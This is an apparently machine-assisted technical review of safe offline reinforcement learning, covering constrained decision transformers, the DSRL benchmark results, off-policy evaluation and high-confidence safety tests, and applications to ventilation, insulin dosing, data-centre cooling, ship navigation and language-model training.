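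A user may ask for a combination of return and cost that no recorded journey achieved. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the network for such requests. Suppose the best recorded journey with a cost of at most 5 earned 60 at a cost of 4. If the target is a return of 90 at a cost of 5, the algorithm copies that journey and adds 30 to its return labels and 1 to its cost labels. The network learns to respond to the request with the best safe journey available, which falls short of the requested return but stays within the cost limit.

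Chance causes a deeper problem, because the labels record only what happened, not how likely it was. Suppose half the recorded drivers overtake and half wait. Overtaking causes a crash 10% of the time, and waiting never does. Among the journeys without a crash, 47% include overtaking. A model asked for zero cost will therefore overtake almost as often as the drivers did, and crash on nearly 5% of journeys. The method is most reliable when the same action always has the same result.

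Imitating whole episodes also makes it hard to combine the safe parts of different journeys, as a method that estimates values can.

### Bringing values back

Hu and colleagues add critics to the transformer for this reason. Their Q-learning penalised transformer (QPT) minimises

imitation loss − α₁ Q_r(s, π) + α₂ Q_c(s, π),

where π stands for the action that the transformer predicts. The designer chooses the two weights, which the algorithm rescales by the average size of the Q-values. They amount to a fixed price on cost, and the balance is delicate. On Hopper, adding only the cost term reduced the reward by almost three quarters.

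QPT uses the critics again when it acts. It gives the transformer several pairs of targets and gets an action for each, then takes the action with the highest Q_r among those whose Q_c is within the remaining cost target. This is close to BCQ's procedure, with a transformer in place of the autoencoder and a cost check before the choice. The user also doesn't have to find good targets by trial and error. Hu and colleagues warn that more pairs can make the choice worse, since a wider search is more likely to find actions whose values the critics estimate badly.

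The cost critic increases that danger. Hu and colleagues use the lower of two estimates in the targets for cost as well as reward, which makes actions look safer than they are. QPT's targets reduce this bias by including several recorded costs before relying on an estimate. If each target covered ten recorded steps, the bias in the earlier example of two cost critics would be about 0.5 instead of 5.6. However, some of QPT's targets cover only one step. Taking the higher estimate for cost would remove the downward bias.

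The theorem for QPT assumes that each step has its usual outcome except with a small probability ε. Its bound on the extra cost contains the term

ε (1/p + 3) H²,

where H is the length of an episode and p is the smallest probability, from any starting state, that a recorded episode achieves the target. With ε = 0.001, p = 0.1 and H = 1,000, the term is 13,000, although an episode with a cost of 0 or 1 per step can't cost more than 1,000. Even a little randomness therefore makes the guarantee uninformative over long episodes.

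## Do the learned policies stay within their safety limits in tests?

Batch-constrained methods with a Lagrange multiplier usually exceed their cost limits in tests. Constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) meets them about half the time, often by earning almost no reward. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 do much better on average. Most of the evidence comes from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built in 2023.

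### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators, and 21 of them are from Safety Gymnasium. In 16 of those 21, a point robot or a car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. The other five limit the speed of a running or swimming robot. Eight tasks are from BulletSafetyGym, which has shorter episodes. The remaining nine are from MetaDrive, a driving simulator where collisions, speeding and leaving the road count toward the safety limit.

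For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained several online safe-learning algorithms while gradually changing the cost limit, and pooled the episodes. They then removed episodes whose total reward and cost were nearly the same as those of many others. For MetaDrive, they recorded a standard driving model at different levels of aggressiveness. The benchmark, DSRL, has over 75,000 episodes, and most of its datasets range from very cautious to very risky behaviour. A log from one hospital or one fleet of cars would probably cover a much narrower range, so DSRL may be easier than many real problems in this respect.

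The researchers test each method on each task under three cost limits: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. For each limit, they train with three random seeds and run 20 test episodes per seed, so each published score is an average over 180 episodes.

The normalised reward is 0 for the lowest reward recorded on the task and 1 for the highest. The highest may come from an episode that broke the limit, so a safe policy can't always reach 1. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1.

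### The original results

The main results cover 23 of the tasks. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, BCQ-Lagrangian had a reward of 0.41 and a cost of 2.88, almost three times the limit, while CPQ had a reward of 0.36 and a cost of 3.15. Cloning only the recorded episodes that met the limit gave a reward of 0.27 and a cost of 0.60. On BulletSafetyGym, BCQ-Lagrangian's cost was 3.70. On MetaDrive, CPQ's cost was 0.05, but its reward was −0.06, lower than that of the worst recorded episode.

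The averages for all 38 tasks are similar. Each cell below gives the reward and then the cost.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of all episodes | 0.46 at 3.03 | 0.64 at 3.36 | 0.42 at 2.06 | 7 |
| Cloning of safe episodes | 0.34 at 0.75 | 0.52 at 0.82 | 0.18 at 0.58 | 31 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 at 3.29 | 0.74 at 3.11 | 0.54 at 2.05 | 8 |
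| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.39 at 2.70 | 0.48 at 3.80 | 0.02 at 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.27 at 2.79 | 0.33 at 1.12 | −0.06 at 0.06 | 20 |
| *COptiDICE* | 0.37 at 2.65 | 0.55 at 2.55 | 0.58 at 2.77 | 8 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 0.54 at 1.06 | 0.68 at 1.04 | 0.42 at 0.80 | 21 |

BCQ-Lagrangian met the cost limit on eight tasks, and cloning all episodes, which ignores the limit, met it on seven. Their average costs were also close in all three simulators. This comparison counts most against the Lagrangian approach. BCQ-Lagrangian earned more reward, so its critics were learning something useful, but its multiplier hardly reduced cost below that of the recorded behaviour.

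CPQ stayed within its safety limits on 20 tasks, but it was clearly useful on only six of them. On the other 14, including all nine in MetaDrive, its reward was below 0.05.

Cloning the safe episodes was the most reliable method, though it still exceeded the limit on seven tasks. Its weakness is that it can't combine parts of different episodes to earn more reward. It also needs enough recorded episodes that already meet the limit.

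### Reckless on one task, inert on another

The same algorithm can fail in opposite directions on different tasks:

| Method | Task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | Car pressing buttons, harder version | 0.37 | 12.51 |
| CPQ | Four-legged robot with a speed limit | −1.01 | 0.00 |
| CPQ | Point robot reaching goals, easier version | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 1.05 | 18.21 |
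| BCQ-Lagrangian | Walker2d with a speed limit | 0.79 | 0.17 |

CPQ's normalised cost of 12.51 is higher than even the costliest episode in its training data for that task would give. That episode had a cost of 300, and a policy with the same cost under all three limits would have a normalised cost of (300/20 + 300/40 + 300/80)/3 = 8.75. CPQ's policies must therefore have averaged more than 300 under at least one limit.

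Liu and colleagues blame inaccurate cost estimates, which can be too high or too low. An experiment with BCRL, the method that gives each state a cost budget, partly supports this. Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training its cost critic after 20% of the usual steps and tested the resulting policies on six tasks. On the two tasks in which a car drives in circles, the cost rose from about 0.5 to 2.79 and 2.49. On a third task the cost was slightly over the limit, and on the other three it stayed within it. Brahmanage and Kumar call the effect minor, but on the circle tasks the cost went from within the limit to more than twice the limit.

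Task design also affects the policies' costs. Safety Gymnasium and BulletSafetyGym both include a task in which a car drives in circles, and the rules are almost identical. CPQ's cost was 2.29 on the easier Safety Gymnasium version and 0.33 on the BulletSafetyGym one, while BCQ-Lagrangian's was 5.25 and 1.89. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety Gymnasium's longer episodes (500 steps, compared with 300 in BulletSafetyGym) and shorter time steps. Their explanation is plausible, since a cost critic has to predict costs further ahead when episodes are long, but they did not test it separately.

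Random starting layouts, used in many Safety Gymnasium tasks, also make the limits harder to meet. A robot may happen to start with a clear path to its goal, so the data contain episodes whose high reward and zero cost result more from the layout than from the policy. The constrained decision transformer, which imitates episodes with the requested reward and cost, exceeded the limit on most of the goal and button tasks. It met the limit every time on the speed-limit tasks, which involve little randomness.

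### Smaller, mislabelled and one-sided data

Liu and colleagues also removed episodes from the datasets, which raised costs for most methods. BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ were among the most sensitive, while the constrained decision transformer's results changed little.

In a second test, 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost episodes were mislabelled with a cost below the limit and a high reward. Real records could contain similar errors if, say, a sensor failed to register some collisions. Several methods got much worse. On Safety Gymnasium, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose. CPQ does not protect against this kind of error, because it raises the estimated cost only of unfamiliar actions, and the mislabelled actions are in the data.

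The third test removed particular kinds of episode from the training data. One version dropped the higher-reward half of the low-cost episodes, which left risky behaviour as the main source of high reward. On BulletSafetyGym, policies trained on these data usually had high rewards and high costs. The other version dropped the higher-reward half of the high-cost episodes, and the policies tended to become safer. Both versions used the same cost limits, so how well a policy kept to its limit depended partly on which episodes it was trained on.

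### Newer methods under the same limits

Brahmanage and Kumar ran several newer methods on all 38 tasks with DSRL's own limits:

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit, of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.34 at 1.10 | 0.60 at 1.01 | 0.74 at 1.24 | 20 |
| CCAC | 0.41 at 3.18 | 0.54 at 1.07 | −0.06 at 0.07 | 22 |
| CAPS | 0.36 at 0.76 | 0.57 at 0.86 | 0.38 at 0.54 | 34 |
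| BCRL | 0.38 at 0.57 | 0.58 at 0.67 | 0.69 at 0.81 | 38 |

BCRL met the limit on every task with either of its two rules for updating the budget. Cloning safe episodes is a useful baseline for judging its rewards. BCRL earned much more than cloning on MetaDrive (0.69 against 0.18), but only slightly more on Safety Gymnasium (0.38 against 0.34).

Some Safety Gymnasium tasks seem close to unsolved. On the harder task of pressing buttons with a car, BCRL met the limit with a cost of 0.27, but its reward was −0.20. CAPS, LSPC and cloning of safe episodes also met the limit, and all had negative rewards. No method in either table was safe on this task with a reward above zero. BCRL's reward was also below 0.1 on three other tasks. A robot that hardly moves would pass the safety test on such tasks, so counting the limits a method meets means little without also looking at its rewards.

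BCRL, CAPS, CCAC and the constrained decision transformer also have an advantage over older methods such as BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ because they can adjust to the cost already incurred in an episode. In its tests, BCRL recalculated the budget at every step from the cost so far and the number of steps left. For example, with a limit of 40 over 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the policy starts with a discounted budget of 4.0. If it has incurred a cost of 30 after 500 steps, the budget falls to about 2.0 and the policy becomes more careful. This adjustment requires measuring costs as they happen, which is easy for collisions but much harder for a side effect that appears a week after a dose.

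### Stricter limits

Chemingui and colleagues ran the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a limit of 5, half of DSRL's strictest limit. The table shows how many of the eight tasks each method completed within the limit. For DSRL's usual limits, the figures for the first three methods come from Liu and colleagues, and those for CCAC and CAPS come from Brahmanage and Kumar.

| Method | Limits of 10, 20 and 40 | Limit of 5 |
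|---|---|---|
| Cloning of safe episodes | 6 | 1 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 5 | 2 |
| CPQ | 4 | 5 |
| CCAC | 7 | 4 |
| CAPS | 7 | 6 |

Cloning safe episodes, the most reliable of the original methods, failed on seven of the eight tasks. With a limit of 5, fewer recorded episodes qualify as safe, and a clone that is slightly less safe than its examples is more likely to exceed the limit. CPQ succeeded on five tasks, which looks like an improvement, but it earned a reward of 0.03 or less on three of them.

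Only O3SRL met the limit on all eight tasks, with rewards from 0.25 to 0.96. On seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 10, O3SRL met the limit on six, CAPS on five, and FISOR, which aims for no violations, on four. FISOR's cost was about 15 and 18 times the limit on the two tasks in which a point robot moves in circles. O3SRL also met the limit on the swimming task, but its reward was 0.05.

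### When studies disagree about the same method

Koirala and colleagues, who developed LSPC, had reported better results than the rerun shows, but the two studies measured different things. They trained for a million steps, tested the policy in the simulator every 20,000 steps and reported results for the best version. Brahmanage and Kumar trained for 100,000 or 200,000 steps, as DSRL prescribes, and reported results for the final policy.

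They then repeated the original procedure, and the number of tasks on which LSPC stayed within the limit rose from 20 to 37. The one remaining task had a cost of 1.01. On the harder point-robot circle task, LSPC's cost fell from 4.18 to 0.00, but its reward also fell, from 0.67 to 0.44. The longer training may explain part of the improvement, but the 50 rounds of testing in the simulator also gave 50 chances to find a policy that happened to be safe. Someone with only recorded data can't run those tests.

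The conflicting results for CCAC are harder to explain. Guo and colleagues reported that it beat the best existing methods by a large margin in both safety and task performance. In Brahmanage and Kumar's rerun, it met the limit on only six of the 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks and earned a negative reward on every MetaDrive task. Both reruns used Guo and colleagues' released code, but their results also differ from each other. On a task where a ball-shaped robot had to move in circles, CCAC's cost was 0.46 in one rerun and 10.19 in the other.

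The limits differed, but chance in training seems to matter more. CCAC's cost of 10.19 is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 17.65. Since costs can't be negative, two runs must have had almost no cost and the third about 31 times the permitted cost. A user who trained CCAC once could have got either kind of policy, and couldn't have known which before running it.

### Averages that conceal violations

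DSRL averages its scores over three limits, so a policy can pass while exceeding the strictest one. For example, a policy that ignores the limit and always has a cost of 34 would have normalised costs of 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43 under limits of 20, 40 and 80. The average is 0.99, which is below 1, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the lowest limit by 70%.

Averaging over episodes has a similar effect. A policy with no cost in 19 episodes and 15 times the limit in the twentieth averages 0.75 times the limit. Averaging matches the usual soft constraint, which limits only the expected total cost. For many uses, the share of episodes that exceed the limit would be more informative, but the main results of these studies give only means and, in most cases, standard deviations.

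Some results were well over the limit, judging by the standard deviations. On the easier button task with the point robot, BCRL's cost had a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs are never negative, at least one result must have been around six times the limit or higher.

Rare serious accidents may not appear in the tests. If a policy causes a serious accident in 1% of episodes, a test of 20 episodes will include none 82% of the time. Even the 180 episodes used to compute one DSRL score would include none 16% of the time.

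### Tuning by trial

Whether the policies meet their limits in these tests also depends on settings that a purely offline user would struggle to choose. BCRL uses different settings in each simulator, which Brahmanage and Kumar chose through manual experiments and an automated search. One of them, the cost expectile, controls how much weight the cost critic gives to the lowest-cost recorded actions. On a running task with a ball-shaped robot, BCRL's cost was 0.07 with the expectile at 0.2, the value they chose for BulletSafetyGym, and 3.09 at 0.3, the value they chose for Safety Gymnasium.

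No single value was safest on every task. On the swimming task, a value of 0.2 gave a cost of 2.19, while 0.3 gave 0.98. BCRL's safe results on all 38 tasks therefore show that safe settings exist for each simulator, but not that someone could find them from recorded data.

O3SRL has the same problem with its list of multipliers. On the drone circle task with a limit of 40, evenly spaced multipliers earned a reward of 0.45. Chemingui and colleagues raised this to 0.65 with a list containing more low values, but they saw the gain only when they ran the policies.

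Better tuning might help the older methods too. Liu and colleagues used the same multiplier settings for BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian on every task, so the methods' scores may understate what each could achieve. But a user would still have no safe way to do the tuning.

### Untested conditions

Every DSRL task uses the same simulator and the same cost rule for the training data and the test episodes. Outside a simulator, traffic may change after the data were recorded, and people may disagree about what counts as a violation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three simulators are a narrow base and ask for datasets from real systems.

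The original DSRL suite also has no version of CQL with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. BCQ and CQL handle unfamiliar actions too differently for BCQ-Lagrangian's results to be used instead, so the suite's results don't show whether CQL's pessimism about reward would make a cost limit easier to meet.

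## How have these methods been applied, and how was safety checked before use?

Researchers have applied BCQ, CQL and related methods to ventilators, insulin pumps, cooling systems and ships. Only the cooling application reached live use. Researchers tested the others in simulators or estimated their performance from past records, and these two checks can give conflicting results. In a 2026 ventilation study, CQL did better than the clinicians on the estimate from past records but worse on simulated patients.

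A hospital can't measure a policy's safety cost by trying it on patients, so it has to estimate the cost from the outcomes of its doctors' decisions, which is called off-policy evaluation. The estimate is least reliable where the policy differs most from what the doctors did, which is also where the policy could do the most good or harm.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have made more likely. The weight of an episode with T decisions is

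w = π(a₁ | s₁)/π_β(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_T | s_T)/π_β(a_T | s_T),

and the estimated cost is the average of w times the episode's cost. If doctors chose a setting 20% of the time and the new policy would choose it 40% of the time, that decision contributes a factor of 2. The probabilities of the patient's responses cancel, so the method needs no model of the patient.

The estimate is correct on average only if the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take, a condition that *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes as standard. Hospital records also don't include the probability of a doctor choosing each treatment, so analysts have to estimate it, and errors in those estimates bias the result.

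The larger problem is variance. Suppose an episode has 18 decisions, doctors choose the usual setting 80% of the time, and the policy chooses it 90% of the time. Then 10,000 recorded episodes give about as precise an estimate as 3,400 episodes run under the policy itself would.

Now suppose that doctors choose between two settings with equal probability and the policy always picks the first. On average, one episode in 262,144 matches the policy throughout and gets a weight of 262,144, while all other episodes get a weight of zero. With 10,000 records, there is a 96% chance that none matches, and the estimated cost is then zero however dangerous the policy is. Q-learning policies usually take the single action with the highest value, so they tend to resemble this second case.

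### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation, which Le and colleagues used inside their constrained game, works one step at a time, so it avoids importance sampling's long product of probability ratios. It trains a cost critic Q_c for the fixed policy π and averages Q_c(s, π(s)) over the patients' starting states. If a patient's doctors agreed with the policy on only one day, the estimate still uses that day's data, so it varies much less than an importance sampling estimate.

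The drawback is bias. If π picks a dose that no doctor gave, the critic has to extrapolate, as it does in training, and its errors accumulate in the same way. An evaluation that uses the same records also tends to repeat the policy's mistakes. If three patients happened to do well on a dangerous drug, the policy may choose that drug and the evaluation may then score it highly. Evaluating on different patients avoids relying on the same chance outcomes, but both networks may still extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

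*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier comparison in which the method was consistently the most accurate choice for health care. Chemingui and colleagues, however, call off-policy evaluation highly unstable and designed O3SRL to train without it. Policies trained this way still need to be evaluated before anyone uses them.

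### Rejecting a policy unless it passes

An estimate of 7% under a limit of 10% is little comfort if it could easily be off by five points. A high-confidence test therefore compares the limit with an upper bound on the cost:

1. Split the recorded episodes into two parts and train the policy on the first.
2. Estimate the policy's cost from the second part.
3. Calculate a bound that the true expected cost exceeds with probability at most δ.
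4. Release the policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

Methods with this kind of guarantee are called Seldonian algorithms. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a one-sided t-test for the bound. They set the cost to 1 when the agent violates a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, which makes the limit easy to read as a discounted probability of failure. The bound is

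mean + t × s/√n,

where n is the number of test episodes, s is the standard deviation of their estimates, and t is about 1.65 when δ = 0.05 and n is large.

For example, the limit on severe side effects might be 10%, and 28 of 400 test patients (7%) might have had one. If the new policy acts exactly as the doctors did, every weight is 1 and s is 0.256. The bound is then 0.07 + 1.65 × 0.256/20 = 0.091, which is below 0.10, so the policy passes.

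Suppose the policy chooses the usual setting 90% of the time instead of 80%, over 18 decisions, and the weighted estimate is again 7%. If the weights are unrelated to the side effects, s rises to 0.45 and the bound to 0.107. The test then rejects the policy, although the estimated risk hasn't changed. Passing would take about 610 patients.

The t-test assumes that the average of the estimates is roughly normal. Hoeffding's inequality needs no such assumption, only the largest possible estimate b:

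mean + b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With weights of 1, this gives a bound of 0.131 for the same 400 patients, and passing would take about 1,660 patients. For the policy that differs from the doctors', the largest possible weight is 8.3, and passing would take more than 115,000 patients.

The t-test can fail badly when no record matches the policy, as in the example. Every estimate is then zero, so s and the test's bound are also zero, and the test passes a policy about which the data contain no information. Hoeffding's inequality would reject the policy because b is 262,144.

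Testing several policies also raises the chance that a dangerous one passes by luck. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* divides δ among the tests to prevent this. With 20 candidates and a total δ of 0.05, each test gets 0.0025 and t rises to 2.82. The policy that acts like the doctors then has a bound of 0.106, so it fails, although it passed when tested alone.

If no candidate policy passes the safety test, *SNPL* (2025) returns the existing policy. It learns and evaluates policies together, adding random noise to the bounds and thresholds when it selects candidates. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) starts from the behaviour policy's value, measured directly from the records, and adds the estimated change and an allowance for error. This suits a hospital that knows its current rate of side effects well and is mainly uncertain about how a new policy would change it.

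These tests limit the chance of accepting a policy whose average cost is too high, but they don't limit the harm to any one patient. They also assume that future patients resemble past ones and that the records include everything that guided the doctors' decisions. If doctors gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked ill in ways nobody wrote down, the bound can be wrong no matter how many records there are.

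### Choosing settings without running the policy

The same difficulty affects the choice of settings, such as CQL's α or BCQ's threshold. The safest option is to keep the published defaults, as Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022) did in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, because tuning would have meant trying policies on patients. The defaults may suit the new task badly, though, and CQL is especially sensitive to its settings.

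A value estimate outside the range of possible returns can reveal a broken policy. In Kondrup and colleagues' ventilation data, no patient's return could exceed 1, yet the average estimate for double deep Q-learning, a method with no offline safeguard, was above 1. This check catches only gross errors, because a policy with an estimate of 0.9 could be just as bad.

Another option is to rank the settings by fitted Q evaluation on patients left out of training. The setting that ranks first then tends to be one whose value was overestimated. If 20 settings give equally good policies and the estimates have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.09 too high on average. One remedy is to divide the patients into three groups, one for training, one for ranking the settings and one for a single high-confidence test of the winner. This leaves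 less data for each step, and a small hospital may not have enough.

### Mechanical ventilation

Kondrup and colleagues trained a CQL policy called DeepVent on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one hospital in Boston. They divided the first 72 hours of each patient's ventilation into four-hour steps. At each step the policy sees 36 measurements and chooses one of seven ranges for each of three settings: the volume of each breath, the oxygen concentration, and the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out. The reward is 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 if not, plus a smaller reward at each step for changes in a severity score. (As printed, the formula rewards a rising score, which means a sicker patient. This is probably a misprint.)

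Fitted Q evaluation gave DeepVent a value of 0.743, compared with 0.572 for behavioural cloning. The doctors' average return was 0.502. If discounting is ignored, DeepVent's advantage over the doctors would mean a rise in survival from 75% to 87%, or about half as many deaths, which would be an extraordinary effect for three ventilator settings.

There are reasons to doubt this result. The doctors' figure comes directly from recorded outcomes, while the others are estimates. The clone, which only imitates the doctors, scores 0.07 higher than they do, so the estimates may be too high. The training discount factor of 0.75 is also odd, because at the first decision it reduces survival after a full 18-step episode to less than 1% of its value. Unless most episodes were very short, the evaluation must have used a higher discount factor, which means the policy was trained for one objective and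 judged on another.

The ventilator settings DeepVent chose are the better evidence for CQL. Most of its breath volumes were between 5 and 7.5 ml per kilogram, close to clinical guidance, while double deep Q-learning often chose more than 15, which doctors rarely use. DeepVent's choices also changed little for the quarter of patients who had at least one extreme measurement. Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge that their performance figures are estimates and call for tests in simulators or clinics.

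Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test in a simulator. They used records of 11,585 patients and let the policy choose among 13,440 combinations of five settings in each two-hour step. That leaves an average of 37 records per combination, across patients in every condition. (Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, avoid dividing continuous settings into ranges by adapting other offline methods to handle both kinds of setting.)

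Yu and colleagues' method, T-CQL, adds a transformer that reads the patient's recent history. T-CQL also multiplies CQL's penalty by exp(βu), where u is the variance of a network output over that history, which they treat as a measure of uncertainty. As the loss is written, however, training can reduce the penalty by pushing u to zero, which leaves an ordinary CQL penalty.

The researchers checked each policy by fitted Q evaluation and then on 98 "digital twins", simulated patients from a heart and lung model they had calibrated with data from a hospital in Aachen. The safety limits were a blood oxygen pressure of at least 60 mmHg, a carbon dioxide pressure of at most 60 mmHg and a peak airway pressure of at most 35 cmH₂O.

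| Policy | Fitted Q evaluation | All limits met on the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| CQL | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

CQL had a much higher estimated value than the clinicians but met the limits less often than they did. BCQ had a lower estimate than CQL and was safer. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that retrospective evaluation is unreliable. They may be right, but the evaluation also estimated return, while the tests on the twins checked limits on blood gases and peak pressure that had no cost critic. A fairer test of off-policy evaluation would have estimated the violation rate from the records and compared it with the rate on the twins.

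T-CQL's lead over the clinicians is also small. The percentages correspond to 47 and 43 of the 98 twins, a difference of four, and T-CQL still broke a limit more than half the time.

### Insulin dosing

Emerson and colleagues tested BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC on 30 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The policy sets the background dose of an insulin pump every three minutes. The training data, equivalent to 208 days per patient, came from a conventional feedback controller tuned for each patient, with noise added to its doses. The reward penalises low blood glucose more heavily than high, because low glucose is the more immediate danger.

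The researchers ran the finished policies for ten simulated days. The table shows the share of time that glucose was below, within and above the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dl.

| Policy | In range | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 61.6% | 0.4% | 38.0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 33.2% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 43.7% |
| TD3+BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 34.5% |

All three methods kept time with low glucose well under the recommended maximum of 4%. BCQ increased time in range but more than doubled the time spent too low. CQL almost eliminated low glucose but increased high glucose, which damages blood vessels over the years. CQL still earned more reward than the controller, so this trade-off was consistent with its objective. TD3+BC had the best balance of the three. Controlling both harms would require a separate limit on each, which none of the methods had.

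Data quality mattered a great deal. When Emerson and colleagues trained TD3+BC on data from the twentieth-best controller settings instead of the best, patients spent 8.1 percentage points more time with low blood glucose, bringing the total to about twice the recommended maximum. The policy was still 4.7 points safer than the controller it had learned from. About 100 days of data, a feasible amount to collect from a real patient, were enough for TD3+BC to beat the conventional controller. But simulators of this kind generally leave out exercise, stress and illness.

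### Cooling a data centre

The best evidence from live use comes from a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on past operating data from two server rooms and then used them to control the fans and water valves of the cooling units. In a room with 11 units, the policy adjusts 22 settings every few minutes, one for the fans and one for the water valve of each unit.

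The policy learns much as in TD3+BC, by maximising estimated value while staying close to recorded actions. It also uses a learned model of how heat moves through the room, with a constraint from physics that the model should work equally well with time reversed. The reward includes penalties, with fixed weights, that grow as temperatures approach or pass their thresholds. There is no cost critic or Lagrange multiplier, so safety depends on the designer choosing those weights well.

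The operator checked safety through a gradual rollout, letting the policy control four units at first, then six, and finally all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limits. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one every 670 hours. That alone would be weak assurance for a data centre, but the temperatures also stayed well below the threshold.

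The policy cut the ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' by 14–21%. The reductions for four units (14–18%) were measured against conventional control in the same week in May. Those for six units (16% in both rooms) and for all units (20% and 21%) were measured in autumn against that same week in May, so the season may account for part of these reductions.

Zhan and colleagues compared methods on a separate testbed with 22 real servers and one cooling unit, because temperature violations were unacceptable in the data centre. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22°C. CQL saved energy but did poorly on thermal safety, while their own method had no violations. CQL's penalty discourages unfamiliar actions, so it doesn't prevent familiar ones that save energy by letting the room warm up.

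In an earlier project, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane saved about 9% and 13% of energy in live experiments at two sites. The paper reports difficulties with evaluation, learning from offline data and satisfying constraints. Such deployments remain uncommon, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

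### Ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL, their method with a cost budget, on navigation in the crowded Singapore Strait, using about two years of recorded ship tracks. The policy earns a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel.

The test took place in a simulator that replays real ship traffic. One ship followed the policy, and the others repeated their recorded paths. The test covered the most congested 20% of situations, with 100 episodes for each of three training runs.

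| Policy | Close-encounter rate | Reached destination | Average distance from the captain's track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

BCRL had slightly fewer close encounters than the captains and usually arrived. CCAC had the fewest, but it never reached the destination, and its average speed of 21 metres per second is unrealistic for a cargo ship.

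Replayed ships also can't react to the ship being controlled, whereas ships in the real strait might give way or turn unexpectedly. The recorded paths already include other captains' reactions to the original ship, so the simulator becomes less realistic as the policy moves further from that ship's track. This affects BCRL least, because it stayed closest to the track. The results are a reasonable first check, but they don't show how BCRL would behave in live traffic.

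### Language models

The same mechanisms are also used to train language models. Implicit language Q-learning (Snell et al., 2022) applies a CQL penalty to the values of words. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a model on human preferences and uses a Lagrange multiplier to constrain harm.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test like the one for side effects. The method trains a candidate model on part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on the expected harmfulness of its responses. If the bound is too high, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

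Language models are easier to check before use than hospital treatment policies in one respect, because developers can generate a model's responses and score them for harm before anyone relies on them. They don't have to infer the model's behaviour from records of another policy's decisions. The result still depends on how accurately the score measures harm, and it applies only to prompts like those in the test.
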